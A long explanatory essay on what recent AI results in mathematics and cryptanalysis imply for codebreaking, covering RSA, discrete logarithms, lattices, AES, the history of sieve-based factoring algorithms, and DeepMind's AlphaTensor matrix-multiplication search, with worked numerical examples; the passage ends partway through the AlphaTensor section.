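# What AI discoveries in mathematics and algorithms say about future codebreaking

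## What would a mathematical discovery have to do to break a cipher?

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic algorithms or reduce the resources needed to break them. Until recently, people devised the attacks and computers only carried them out. Since 2022, AI systems have found new schemes for multiplying matrices and new combinatorial constructions, and have written proofs of research-level theorems. In 2026, language models also produced new attacks on cryptographic schemes. It is still unclear whether AI will find better algorithms for solving the mathematical problems that protect banking and messaging, or whether it will keep succeeding only on problems where a computer can search for an answer and check it quickly.

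Cryptographers call a basic algorithm such as AES or RSA a primitive, to distinguish it from the software and protocols that use it. AES is a symmetric cipher, which means the sender and receiver share one secret key. RSA is a public-key scheme, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt or sign. A web browser typically uses a public-key signature to check that a site is genuine and a symmetric cipher to encrypt the traffic that follows.

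### The problems behind public-key schemes

A public-key scheme needs a calculation that is quick to do but slow to reverse, plus a secret shortcut (a "trapdoor") for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of mathematical objects that meet these requirements, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He adds that too few people have studied even the old ones, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

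RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a moment, but someone who has only 8,051 and tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. In a 2,048-bit key, a common size, the product has about 617 decimal digits. Trying primes in order is hopeless at that size, and the number field sieve, the fastest published general method on ordinary computers, is still far too slow. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the public factoring record was 896 bits in September 2026.

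The discrete logarithm problem is to find an exponent. For example, the remainders when successive powers of 3 are divided by 17 are 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12 and so on. The 13th power gives 12, but the remainders follow no visible order, so the obvious way to find that exponent is to compute the powers one by one until 12 appears. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or replace numbers with points on an elliptic curve, where the best known attacks are slower still. A large quantum computer could solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, so standards bodies have been moving to "post-quantum" schemes built on other problems.

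Many of those schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A small example in the plane consists of every point reachable by adding and subtracting whole copies of the arrows (7, 14) and (4, 9). The task is to find the shortest arrow from the origin to another grid point, which here is (2, 1), or twice the first arrow minus three times the second. In two dimensions, a method much like Euclid's algorithm for common divisors finds it quickly. In several hundred dimensions, the number of combinations grows so fast that finding the short arrows is impractical.

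Learning with errors (LWE) is a close relative. Suppose someone picks secret numbers a and b and publishes three equations modulo 17, each possibly off by one:

- 2a + 7b ≈ 8
- 5a + 4b ≈ 0
- 11a + 6b ≈ 12

Solving the first two equations with school algebra gives a = 7 and b = 4, which misses the third by 4. The secret was a = 3, b = 5. Tiny errors on the right-hand side are enough to make ordinary elimination fail, and with hundreds of unknowns there are too many possibilities to try them all. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, use versions of LWE on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. This symmetry keeps keys compact but also gives an attacker something more to exploit.

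### Why AES is different

AES does not rest on a single clean mathematical problem. AES-128 puts each 16-byte block through ten rounds. A round replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, blends them in columns (the last round skips this step) and adds key material. After two rounds every byte depends on every byte of the input, and eight more rounds follow. Such ciphers are messy on purpose, and Green compares their design to a farmer who drags a tractor into quicksand and then buries it under cement.

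No theorem about prime numbers would break AES the way a fast factoring method would break RSA. People trust AES because attacks on it have failed since NIST adopted it in 2001. The full cipher is too hard to break, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. These reduced-round attacks show how much safety margin remains, and sometimes they yield a technique that later works against more rounds.

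### Counting the cost

Cryptographers express the number of operations an attack takes as a power of two. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 trial encryptions, or about 11 trillion years on a machine that makes 10^18 trials a second. A scheme has "n bits of security" if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work.

An attack may need data and memory as well as time. The data might be encryptions of messages that the attacker chose, and the memory holds tables of intermediate results. Published attacks on seven-round AES-128 show how unequal these requirements can be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the newest one, which assumes that the victim has encrypted 2^105 chosen messages under the secret key. Green puts the computing at 2^89 cipher operations. At 10^18 operations or messages a second,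 the computing would take about 20 years and collecting the data would take about 1.3 million years. The attack also needs a large lookup table.

Those figures give the concrete complexity, meaning the number of operations at one particular size. Theorists more often give the asymptotic complexity, which is how that number grows as the key length n increases. The table shows one simple formula from each of the usual classes, plus a second polynomial that grows faster.

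| Key length n | Exponential, 2^n | Subexponential, 2^√n | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) | Polynomial, n^10 | Polynomial, n^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^64 | 2^8 | 2^36 | 2^60 | 2^18 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^32 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^30 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^256 | 2^256 | 2^160 | 2^48 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 | 2^1,024 | 2^400 | 2^200 | 2^60 |

As keys get longer, each class eventually becomes faster than the one to its left by an ever larger margin, but this can happen only at very long key lengths. With these formulas, the quasi-polynomial algorithm is slower than the subexponential one at every key length under 65,536 in the table, and real keys are much shorter than that.

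In November 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the kind of structured lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm's constants are apparently bad enough to make it impractical even on a working quantum computer. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of cryptographers formed that month, the algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even at the smallest standard key sizes.

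A polynomial algorithm can be just as useless. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* works through a hypothetical factoring method that takes n^10 steps. For a 2,048-bit key that is 2^110, or 1.3 × 10^33, operations, which would take some 41 million years at 10^18 a second. NIST rates RSA-2048 at about 112 bits of security against known attacks, so this method would be a major mathematical discovery but would take an attacker roughly as much work as existing methods.

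A theorem may improve what people can guarantee about an algorithm without making any program faster. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports a claimed improvement of this kind, by a Google system of AI agents, to the best proven bound on factoring time, which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance set in 1992. Roughly, the old bound has the square root of the key length in its exponent, and the new one has the cube root. The number field sieve already appears to achieve the cube root, though only under unproven assumptions. The new bound also has a constant above 100 in its exponent, so at 2,048 bits, with the smaller terms dropped, it is worse than the old one.

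Constant factors, which theory mostly ignores, can matter a great deal in practice if an attack is already close to affordable. In November 2026 agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA cheaper. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), gives the gains as 1,600-fold for forging signatures when the attacker controls about half of the signed block, and 30-fold for the average cost per key when someone factors many keys together. A factor of 1,600 removes less than 11 bits of security, but it would cut the cost of a $16 million attack to $10,000. Removing 11 bits from RSA-2048 would leave about 101, still too many for anyone to break. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more stay secure. Anthropic's attack on seven-round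 AES gained a factor of 200 to 800 and also left the cipher as safe in practice as before.

In a middle case, an attack still takes exponential time, but with a smaller exponent. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, lowered the expected work of breaking a small version from 2^64 to 2^38. Designers would have to double the key size to restore the lost security.

### What the headlines mix up

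Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk repeated them. Anthropic then announced a different result, the quantum algorithm for lattices. Metz explained in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that it has no effect on systems in use. Much of the confusion in such stories comes from treating very different results as the same.

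Encryption most often fails because of a software bug, which is not a weakness in the mathematics. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. The maintainers can fix the code without replacing the algorithm.

Attacks on weakened versions of a scheme do target its mathematics, but nobody uses those versions. Examples include seven-round AES and RSA keys or HAWK instances far below the recommended size. Round-reduced AES is a deliberately weakened copy of a cipher that has been in use for 25 years, though Metz's otherwise careful guide describes it as an algorithm still in development.

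A better algorithm for the underlying mathematical problem would weaken every scheme that relies on it. People fear such a result, but it is rare. A software patch would not help, so users would need longer keys or a different primitive. An attack can also affect only one design. The attack on HAWK exploits a symmetry in its particular lattice and, according to Anthropic, does not affect other lattice schemes. Such an attack can still break a scheme completely, as happened to SIKE, an earlier candidate for a NIST standard, in an hour on a laptop.

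A practical attack must also cover the parameters that people use. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk at the WAC 8 workshop in August, Saarinen (2026) reviewed recent attacks on McEliece, a public-key scheme built on error-correcting codes. One runs in polynomial time, another runs in subexponential time, and a third is claimed to run in quasi-polynomial time, but each works only in certain parameter ranges. Most require more than 2^256 operations against the standardized version, Classic McEliece.

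The algorithm also has to be correct. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published what looked like a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE, which would have undermined much of post-quantum cryptography. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug that Chen did not know how to fix, according to an update to Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm*. A human-written paper of June 2026 claimed that HAWK keys can be broken in polynomial time if four plausible assumptions hold. The method guesses until it succeeds, so its running time depends on how fast the number of guesses grows. Saarinen built a small version with the help of language models and got 17 successes in 2,467 tries at size 8, and none in 51 at size 16. Fifty-one tries prove little, but a number-theoretic count that governs the odds is better evidence. It rose from 242 to 87,330 between those two sizes,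 and Saarinen estimates that it grows faster than exponentially.

### Two kinds of machine cryptanalysis

"AI codebreaking" covers two activities with little in common, which Saarinen's talk names separately. In *machine-learning cryptanalysis*, researchers train a neural network on samples of plaintext, ciphertext or key material to recover a key or to tell real ciphertext from random data. Examples include Aron Gohr's 2019 attack on the small cipher SPECK and the Salsa work on LWE, which began in 2022. The result is a trained model that can only pick up patterns present in the samples, and a good cipher leaves very few.

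Saarinen uses the term *AI cryptanalysis* for work in which a language model studies the algorithm itself. The model reads the specification and the published attacks, proposes ideas, writes code to test them, and produces an attack or a proof that people can read. His example is the HAWK attack. A neural network's failure to find patterns in AES ciphertext is therefore little evidence about what a language model could find by reasoning about the structure of the cipher's rounds.

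### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the discoveries so far foreshadow new cryptanalytic algorithms, including some against problems that have resisted attack for decades. Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed HAWK paper, told a NIST forum in July that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and raised the possibility that every human-designed cryptosystem might be broken. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that in one year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The researchers who developed CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well language models attack ciphers, expect AI attacks to soon match the best published attacks and sometimes surpass them (quoted in Schneier 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*). Green sees public-key cryptography as an especially promising target.

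The other reading is that AI has succeeded on problems that are easy to search and easy to check. Green's account of HAWK also gives this reading some support. The attack uses no new mathematics but applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It recovers the keys of a weakened instance in a few hours, so anyone can confirm that it works. The AES result can't be checked this way. Mythos found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. Green sees no sign yet of the groundbreaking intuition that real progress against symmetric ciphers would require. CIRG notes that Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes.

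The boundary in the second reading can move. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so many theorems could be checked automatically, though Green warns that experts must still make sure the formal statement matches what its author meant. Factoring shows that it is harder to judge whether a half-formed idea for a faster algorithm is promising. A researcher or a model can confirm a number's two prime factors with one multiplication, but has no comparably quick test for such an idea.

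## How did people find better factoring and discrete logarithm algorithms?

In 1970, people could barely factor a 20-digit number that had no small prime factors. By 2020 the public record was 250 digits. Part of the growth came from faster computers, and the rest came from new algorithms that people then tuned for years. Carl Pomerance, who invented the quadratic sieve and helped turn the number field sieve into a general method, tells the first half of this history in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996).

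### Factoring with two squares

The number 8,051, used earlier as an example for trial division, can also be factored without it. It equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Pomerance was given this problem in a school contest, looked for the trick, gave up and ran out of time.

Squares this convenient are rare for large numbers. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik relaxed the requirement to finding u and v whose squares differ by a multiple of n. Then n divides (u − v)(u + v), and unless n divides u − v or u + v, each of them shares a factor greater than 1 with n. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the greatest common divisor of u − v and n, which is then a factor of n between 1 and n.

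To factor n = 2,041, Kraitchik would square the whole numbers just above √n, subtract n from each square, and keep the results that factor completely into small primes. Mathematicians call such numbers smooth. If the allowed primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, four of the first six results qualify. The other two are 263, which is prime, and 459, which is divisible by 17.

| x | x² − 2,041 | Factorisation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
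|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last four columns, a 1 means the prime has an odd exponent. A product is a square when every prime in it has an even exponent. Here every column adds up to 2, so the product of the four results is a square, 50,400². When divided by 2,041, 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 leaves a remainder of 311, and 50,400 leaves a remainder of 1,416. The remainders differ by 1,105, which shares the factor 13 with 2,041, so 2,041 = 13 × 157.

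Each row of the table is called a "relation". Nobody could pick the right subset by eye from millions of relations, so John Brillhart and Michael Morrison used linear algebra to find it. Once there are more rows than primes, some set of rows must add up to zero modulo 2, and standard methods can find that set. At least half of the possible pairs u and v reveal a factor, so if one pair fails, another combination of rows will probably work.

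A method called index calculus also uses relations to find discrete logarithms, without stepping through all the powers. Each relation becomes an equation for unknown exponents. In the earlier example, we wanted the power of 3 that leaves 12 when divided by 17. The tenth power leaves 8, which is 2³, so three times the logarithm of 2 equals 10 plus some multiple of 16, because the powers repeat every 16 steps. The only solution below 16 is 14. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 and the logarithm of 3 is 1, the logarithm of 12 is 14 + 14 + 1 = 29, or 13 after subtracting 16.

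### How rare smooth numbers are

Allowing more primes makes relations easier to find, but the factoring program then needs more of them. The best compromise depends on how often smooth numbers occur. If a random number has u times as many digits as the largest allowed prime, its chance of being smooth is roughly 1 in u^u. When the largest allowed prime has 6 digits, the chance is about one in ten billion for a 60-digit number, where u is 10, and about one in 300,000 for a 40-digit number. Most of the later breakthroughs came from finding smaller numbers to test or a faster way to test them.

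Richard Schroeppel worked out the resulting cost in unpublished letters in the late 1970s. Number theorists now express such costs in L-notation:

L_n(α, c) = exp((c + o(1)) × (ln n)^α × (ln ln n)^(1−α))

At α = 0 this is a power of ln n, so the running time is polynomial in the key length. At α = 1 it is a power of n, which is exponential in the key length. Values of α in between give subexponential running times. The constant c matters less than α but is still part of the exponent, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, at a rate the formula doesn't specify.

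A new algorithm can therefore lower α, lower c, or run faster without changing either. Schroeppel's estimate gave α = 1/2. Like most estimates in this field, it is heuristic, because it assumes that the numbers being tested are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size.

### From continued fractions to the quadratic sieve

Kraitchik's numbers x² − n grow steadily as x moves away from √n. In 1931 D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed taking numbers from the continued fraction of √n instead, because these always stay below 2√n. Morrison and Brillhart added the linear algebra and in 1975 published the factorisation of 2^128 + 1, which has 39 digits. *The Number Field Sieve*, a set of lecture slides, calls their method the first practical algorithm for large numbers. The method's running time is about L(1/2, √2). John Dixon's random-squares method of 1981 is somewhat slower, but its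 running time can be proved because Dixon chose x at random, so theorems about random smooth numbers apply directly.

The continued fraction method still required a separate trial division for every candidate, and almost every candidate failed. Early in 1981, Pomerance realized that Kraitchik's old polynomial would allow a sieve. The values of x² − 2,041 that are multiples of 5 occur at x = 46, 49, 51, 54 and so on, at the same two places in each block of five. A program can go straight to those places, divide by 5, and do the same for every other small prime. If only 1 is left at a place, the original number there was smooth. The candidates are slightly larger than before, but testing each one takes almost no computation.

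This quadratic sieve lowered c from √2 to 1 and eventually doubled the length of the numbers people could factor. It began as a calculation on paper, without experiments, and people content with continued fractions were slow to try it. Then a team at Sandia Laboratories ran it on a Cray supercomputer and began setting records. Another Sandia team had just designed an RSA chip that relied on 100-digit numbers being too hard to factor, and Sandia had to scrap it. Jim Davis and Peter Montgomery each found ways to switch polynomials when the values grew too large, which barely changed the formula but helped a great deal in practice. In 1994 volunteers on the internet used the quadratic sieve to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit challenge number that a 1970s magazine column had estimated would take 40 quadrillion years to factor.

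Hendrik Lenstra's elliptic curve method of 1985 factors numbers using elliptic curves. A curve taken modulo a hidden prime factor p has roughly p points, and the method succeeds if that number of points has only small prime factors. If it doesn't, the user tries another curve. The running time depends mostly on the smallest prime factor, so the method is excellent for finding factors of about 30 digits but little use against an RSA key, where both primes are large.

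### Getting from 1/2 to 1/3

*Sieve-based factoring*, another set of slides, explains the exponent 1/2 by the size of the numbers that the quadratic sieve tests for smoothness. They are about half as long as n, and numbers of that length are rarely smooth. Lowering the exponent would require testing much smaller numbers.

In 1984, Don Coppersmith found a faster algorithm for discrete logarithms in binary fields. The elements of such a field are polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1, taken modulo a fixed polynomial of degree n. A polynomial is smooth if all its factors have low degree. In these fields (u + v)² = u² + v², because the middle term 2uv vanishes. Coppersmith could therefore start with a polynomial of modest degree, square it repeatedly with little computation, and get another polynomial of modest degree. Each has degree of roughly n^(2/3), whereas the basic method needed one of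 degree close to n. If both are smooth, they give a relation. Working with these lower degrees reduces the total running time to L(1/3).

Factoring followed a few years later, in 1988, when John Pollard circulated a letter about factoring numbers of a special form. He got the idea from a discrete logarithm method by Coppersmith, Andrew Odlyzko and Schroeppel, which used number fields built from square roots. A natural target for Pollard's method was n = 2^512 + 1. Eight times n is 2^515 + 8, the value of x⁵ + 8 at x = 2^103. Let m be 2^103 and let α be a complex root of x⁵ + 8. The number field sieve takes pairs of small integers a and b and tests two quantities, a − bm and a whole number called the norm of a − bα. When both are smooth, the pair is a relation. Multiplying the right relations together gives a square among the ordinary integers and another among the expressions in α. Replacing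 α with m turns the second into an ordinary square modulo n, and the two squares can then be used to factor n by Kraitchik's argument. If n has d digits, the numbers tested for smoothness have about d^(2/3) digits.

Ordinary factorisation can fail for numbers that involve α. For instance, among numbers built from i, the square root of −1, the number 5 has norm 25, which is a square, although 5 itself is not. Leonard Adleman's remedy was to check whether the supposed square is a square modulo a few random primes. For example, −9 passes if one looks only at its factor 3², but it leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, which no square does.

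Pomerance was not keen on the method at first because it seemed to apply to so few numbers. On a flight to a conference in 1989, he estimated that it would factor general numbers in time L(1/3) if all the technical difficulties could be resolved. He, Joe Buhler and Hendrik Lenstra had resolved them by 1990, the same year that Lenstra, his brother Arjen and Mark Manasse finished factoring 2^512 + 1. Most people, including Adleman, still regarded the general version as speculative around then. In April 1996 it took the factoring record with a 130-digit number, using about 15% of the computer time that the quadratic sieve would have needed.

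### What the formulas give for real keys

For the number field sieve, c is the cube root of 64/9, or about 1.923. A 1,024-bit number has ln n ≈ 709.8 and ln ln n ≈ 6.565. Ignoring the o(1) term, the exponent is 1.923 × 8.92 × 3.506 ≈ 60.1, and e^60.1 is about 2^87. The same arithmetic gives the other entries:

| Method | 829 bits (RSA-250) | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fractions, L(1/2, √2) | 2^123 | 2^139 | 2^207 |
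| Quadratic sieve, L(1/2, 1) | 2^87 | 2^98 | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve, L(1/3, 1.923) | 2^79 | 2^87 | 2^117 |

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) warn in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that the o(1) term makes such figures very inaccurate. Their record factorization of RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years on 2.1 GHz processors, or roughly 2^67 clock cycles, far below the 2^79 in the table. The formula is more accurate for comparing the difficulty of different sizes. By the formula, RSA-250 should be 2.7 times as hard to factor as the 795-bit RSA-240, and the measured ratio was 2.8. The same formula gives a 1,024-bit number as about 200 times as hard as RSA-250, and a 2,048-bit number as about a billion times as hard as a 1,024-bit one.

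Since 1990 the gains in factoring have been smaller. In 1993 Coppersmith published a variant with many polynomials that lowers c to 1.902, which reduces security by about one bit at either key size. Boudot and colleagues gained more from careful parameter choices and a faster way to test many candidates for smoothness at once. They also computed a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime. By the formula, this should have taken 2.25 times the work of the 768-bit record from 2016, but on identical processors they collected relations in 3,100 core-years, compared with the earlier team's 4,000. This was nearly a threefold improvement, from ideas that specialists had mostly known for years.

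### The 2013 discrete logarithm algorithms

A finite field has p^n elements for some prime p, called its characteristic. For fields of small characteristic, such as 2 or 3, the best discrete logarithm algorithms had kept a running time of L(1/3) since Coppersmith's. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2016) recount in *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* how that changed within a few months.

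Researchers had been looking for smaller polynomials, in the hope that more of them would be smooth. The new idea was to construct polynomials that were guaranteed to be smooth. It starts from a textbook identity. In a field of q elements, X^q − X is the product of the factors X − a, where a runs over every element of the field. With q = 3, X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2). Replacing X with a fraction (αX + β)/(γX + δ) and clearing the denominators gives a polynomial that still splits into linear factors. For q = 16, a random polynomial of the same degree splits this way about once in 356 trillion, while polynomials of the special shape this substitution produces do so about once in 4,096, and researchers can use the identity to find exactly which ones.

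In early 2013, Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel found a way to collect relations in polynomial time, and Antoine Joux independently found one at almost the same time. To get the second side of each relation, they chose a description of the field in which X^q equals a quotient of two polynomials of very low degree. Substituting that quotient gives a low-degree expression for the same element, which is smooth often enough by chance.

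The remaining step was to express a given element in terms of the small ones whose logarithms were known. Joux did this partly by solving systems of polynomial equations, which brought the total running time to L(1/4). In June, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues, including Joux (2013), presented a faster method with more elementary building blocks in *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*. Each step rewrites a polynomial of degree D as a product of polynomials of at most half that degree. A step may produce on the order of q²D new polynomials, but halving reaches degree 1 after about log₂ D rounds, so the number of polynomials grows only quasi-polynomially.

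The analysis relied on three unproven assumptions. Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Zumbrägel developed a second quasi-polynomial algorithm, and in *On the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (2015) they proved its running time for infinitely many fields in every characteristic. They could not show that every field has the kind of description the proof needs. In *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (2019), Kleinjung and Wesolowski avoided this problem by describing the field through points on an elliptic curve, which they proved is always possible. Until then, the best proven bound was Pomerance's L(1/2) result from 1987. *A provably quasi-polynomial algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields* (2022) gives another provable method.

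The record for computing discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields rose from 923 bits in 2012 to 9,234 bits in January 2014, though the largest computations used fields whose extra symmetry made the work easier. This weakened pairing-based cryptography, which had relied on small-characteristic fields. One common curve with a nominal 128 bits of security turned out to have at most 59. RSA and discrete logarithms modulo a large prime were unaffected, because nothing like the splitting of X^q − X is available there.

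Granger and colleagues offer two guesses about why nobody found this sooner. After Coppersmith's attack, cryptographers avoided fields of small characteristic, so fewer people studied them. Researchers also assumed that the polynomials in these algorithms would be smooth about as often as random ones. Their running-time estimates depended on that assumption, and they seem not to have considered violating it on purpose.

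In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu made a smaller advance for fields of medium characteristic. They extended the tower number field sieve, which builds one number field on top of another, to fields whose degree n is composite. In favourable cases, this lowered the constant c from about 2.20 to 1.75. The exponent stayed at 1/3, but designers of pairing-based schemes had to choose larger parameters.

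### Elliptic curves

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and nobody has since published a subexponential attack on well-chosen curves that runs on ordinary computers. Index calculus needs elements that break up into small pieces, but points on these curves have no known equivalent of small prime factors.

That leaves methods that work in any group. In the simplest, the attacker tabulates about √N powers of the base, where N is the size of the group, and then takes giant steps from the target until one lands in the table. When N is prime, no method that uses only the group operation can do much better than √N steps. A 256-bit curve therefore takes about 2^128 steps to break, and RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits to be as secure. Standards exclude weak curves, including some whose logarithms an attacker can move into a finite field.

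### How often advances came, and from whom

| Date | Lower exponent α | Lower constant or faster in practice | Factoring record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–80 | L(1/2) for factoring and for discrete logarithms | | About 50 digits |
| 1981–84 | L(1/3) for logarithms in binary fields | Quadratic sieve lowers c from √2 to 1 | 71 digits |
| 1988–90 | L(1/3) for factoring | Quadratic sieve spread over many computers | 116 digits |
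| 1993–96 | L(1/3) for logarithms modulo a prime | c from 1.923 to 1.902 | 130 digits |
| 2009 | | | 232 digits (RSA-768) |
| 2013 | L(1/4), then quasi-polynomial, for small characteristic | | |
| 2016 | | c from 2.20 to 1.75 in some medium-characteristic fields | |
| 2019–20 | | Nearly threefold from tuning | 250 digits (RSA-250) |

Counting factoring and discrete logarithms together, an exponent in the running time fell roughly once a decade. The exponent for factoring fell twice, the second time around 1990. No factoring method published between then and 2020 had a heuristic exponent below 1/3.

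Most of these advances combined known tools. Morrison and Brillhart joined an idea from 1931 to linear algebra, and the quadratic sieve applied the sieve of Eratosthenes to Kraitchik's polynomial. Coppersmith's algorithm and the 2013 results both exploited identities that any algebra student knows. Two advances introduced objects that were new to factoring: elliptic curves in 1985 and number fields of higher degree in 1988. Mathematicians had studied both for a century or more, so the discovery was that existing theory applied to factoring. This history is encouraging for the use of language models trained on a wide range of mathematics. A model would still have to identify a promising combination, and pencil-and-paper estimates of running time are only a partial guide. Pomerance says that algorithms invented from such estimates alone usually turn out too awkward to compete, and that he was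 lucky with the quadratic sieve.

Few people were involved in finding these algorithms. In the middle of the twentieth century most textbooks barely mentioned factoring large numbers, which seemed trivial because it was possible in principle. Seven people account for the main steps from Pollard's letter to a general number field sieve: Pollard, the two Lenstras, Manasse, Buhler, Pomerance and Adleman. Nine account for the small-characteristic algorithms of 2013 and 2014. Progress may have been slow partly because so little effort went into it, which would leave room for a machine that can try many more ideas. Small characteristic fits this explanation best, because the breakthrough used simple ingredients in a neglected area. Factoring fits it less well, because RSA has drawn far more attention since the 1980s than factoring ever had before, yet the exponent has not improved. Discrete logarithms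 modulo large primes also offer less structure to exploit, and Granger and colleagues expect that progress there will take fundamentally new ideas.

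## How did AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find new algorithms and constructions?

Google DeepMind built three systems that try far more ideas than a person could and keep those that do well in an automatic test. AlphaTensor (2022) searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use program search, in which a language model writes programs, a test called the evaluator scores them, and the model then revises the best ones. Matrix multiplication plays only a small part in codebreaking, mostly in attacks that end with solving large systems of equations, but it is the best-documented case of machines finding new algorithms.

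### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the textbook rule takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. In the table, the first matrix has a, b in its top row and c, d in its bottom row, and the second has e, f and g, h in the same positions. The last column gives the values of Strassen's products when a to d are 1, 2, 3, 4 and e to h are 5, 6, 7, 8.

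| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| P2 | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| P3 | a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| P4 | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| P5 | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| P6 | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| P7 | (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Sums of these products give the answer:

- top left: P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19
- top right: P3 + P5 = 22
- bottom left: P2 + P4 = 43
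- bottom right: P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50

The textbook rule agrees. For the top left entry it gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

Strassen's method saves no time on 2×2 matrices because it needs extra additions, but it can save time on larger ones, where it is applied repeatedly. His formulas never change the order of two factors, so the letters can stand for blocks of numbers instead of single numbers. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, and multiplying two such matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling in size multiplies the number of multiplications by 7, so for N×N matrices it grows like N^2.807, because 2^2.807 ≈ 7. Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. It is at least 2, since the answer has N² entries.

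### Multiplication as a game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such formulas into a single-player game. The board is a tensor, here a cube of numbers. For 2×2 matrices it has 4×4×4 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. A cell starts with a 1 if the product of its two matrix entries is one of the terms added to get its answer entry, and a 0 otherwise. Eight cells start with a 1, including the cell for a, e and the top left.

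In each move, the player chooses a product, such as (a + d)(e + h), and the parts of the answer that will use it. The program then subtracts the matching pattern from the cube. When every cell is 0, the chosen products add up to exactly the right answer, so a finished game proves that the method works. The player tries to finish in as few moves as possible.

Strassen's P1 shows why the game is hard. It is used in the top-left and bottom-right entries of the product, so playing it changes eight cells of the cube. Two of these needed clearing, but the other six were already 0, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. A player who only made moves that reduced this number would never find Strassen's method.

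AlphaTensor is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network takes the cube as input, suggests moves and estimates how many moves remain in the game. A tree search follows the best suggestions several moves ahead, and the network trains on finished games. In most cases of interest, there are more than 10^12 possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

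To make this manageable, the researchers generated 5 million solved examples by choosing products and adding them up to form a tensor. This is much easier than breaking a given tensor into products, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring the result. They also had AlphaTensor play each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since a solution to any of them can be converted into a solution to the original. Training took a week.

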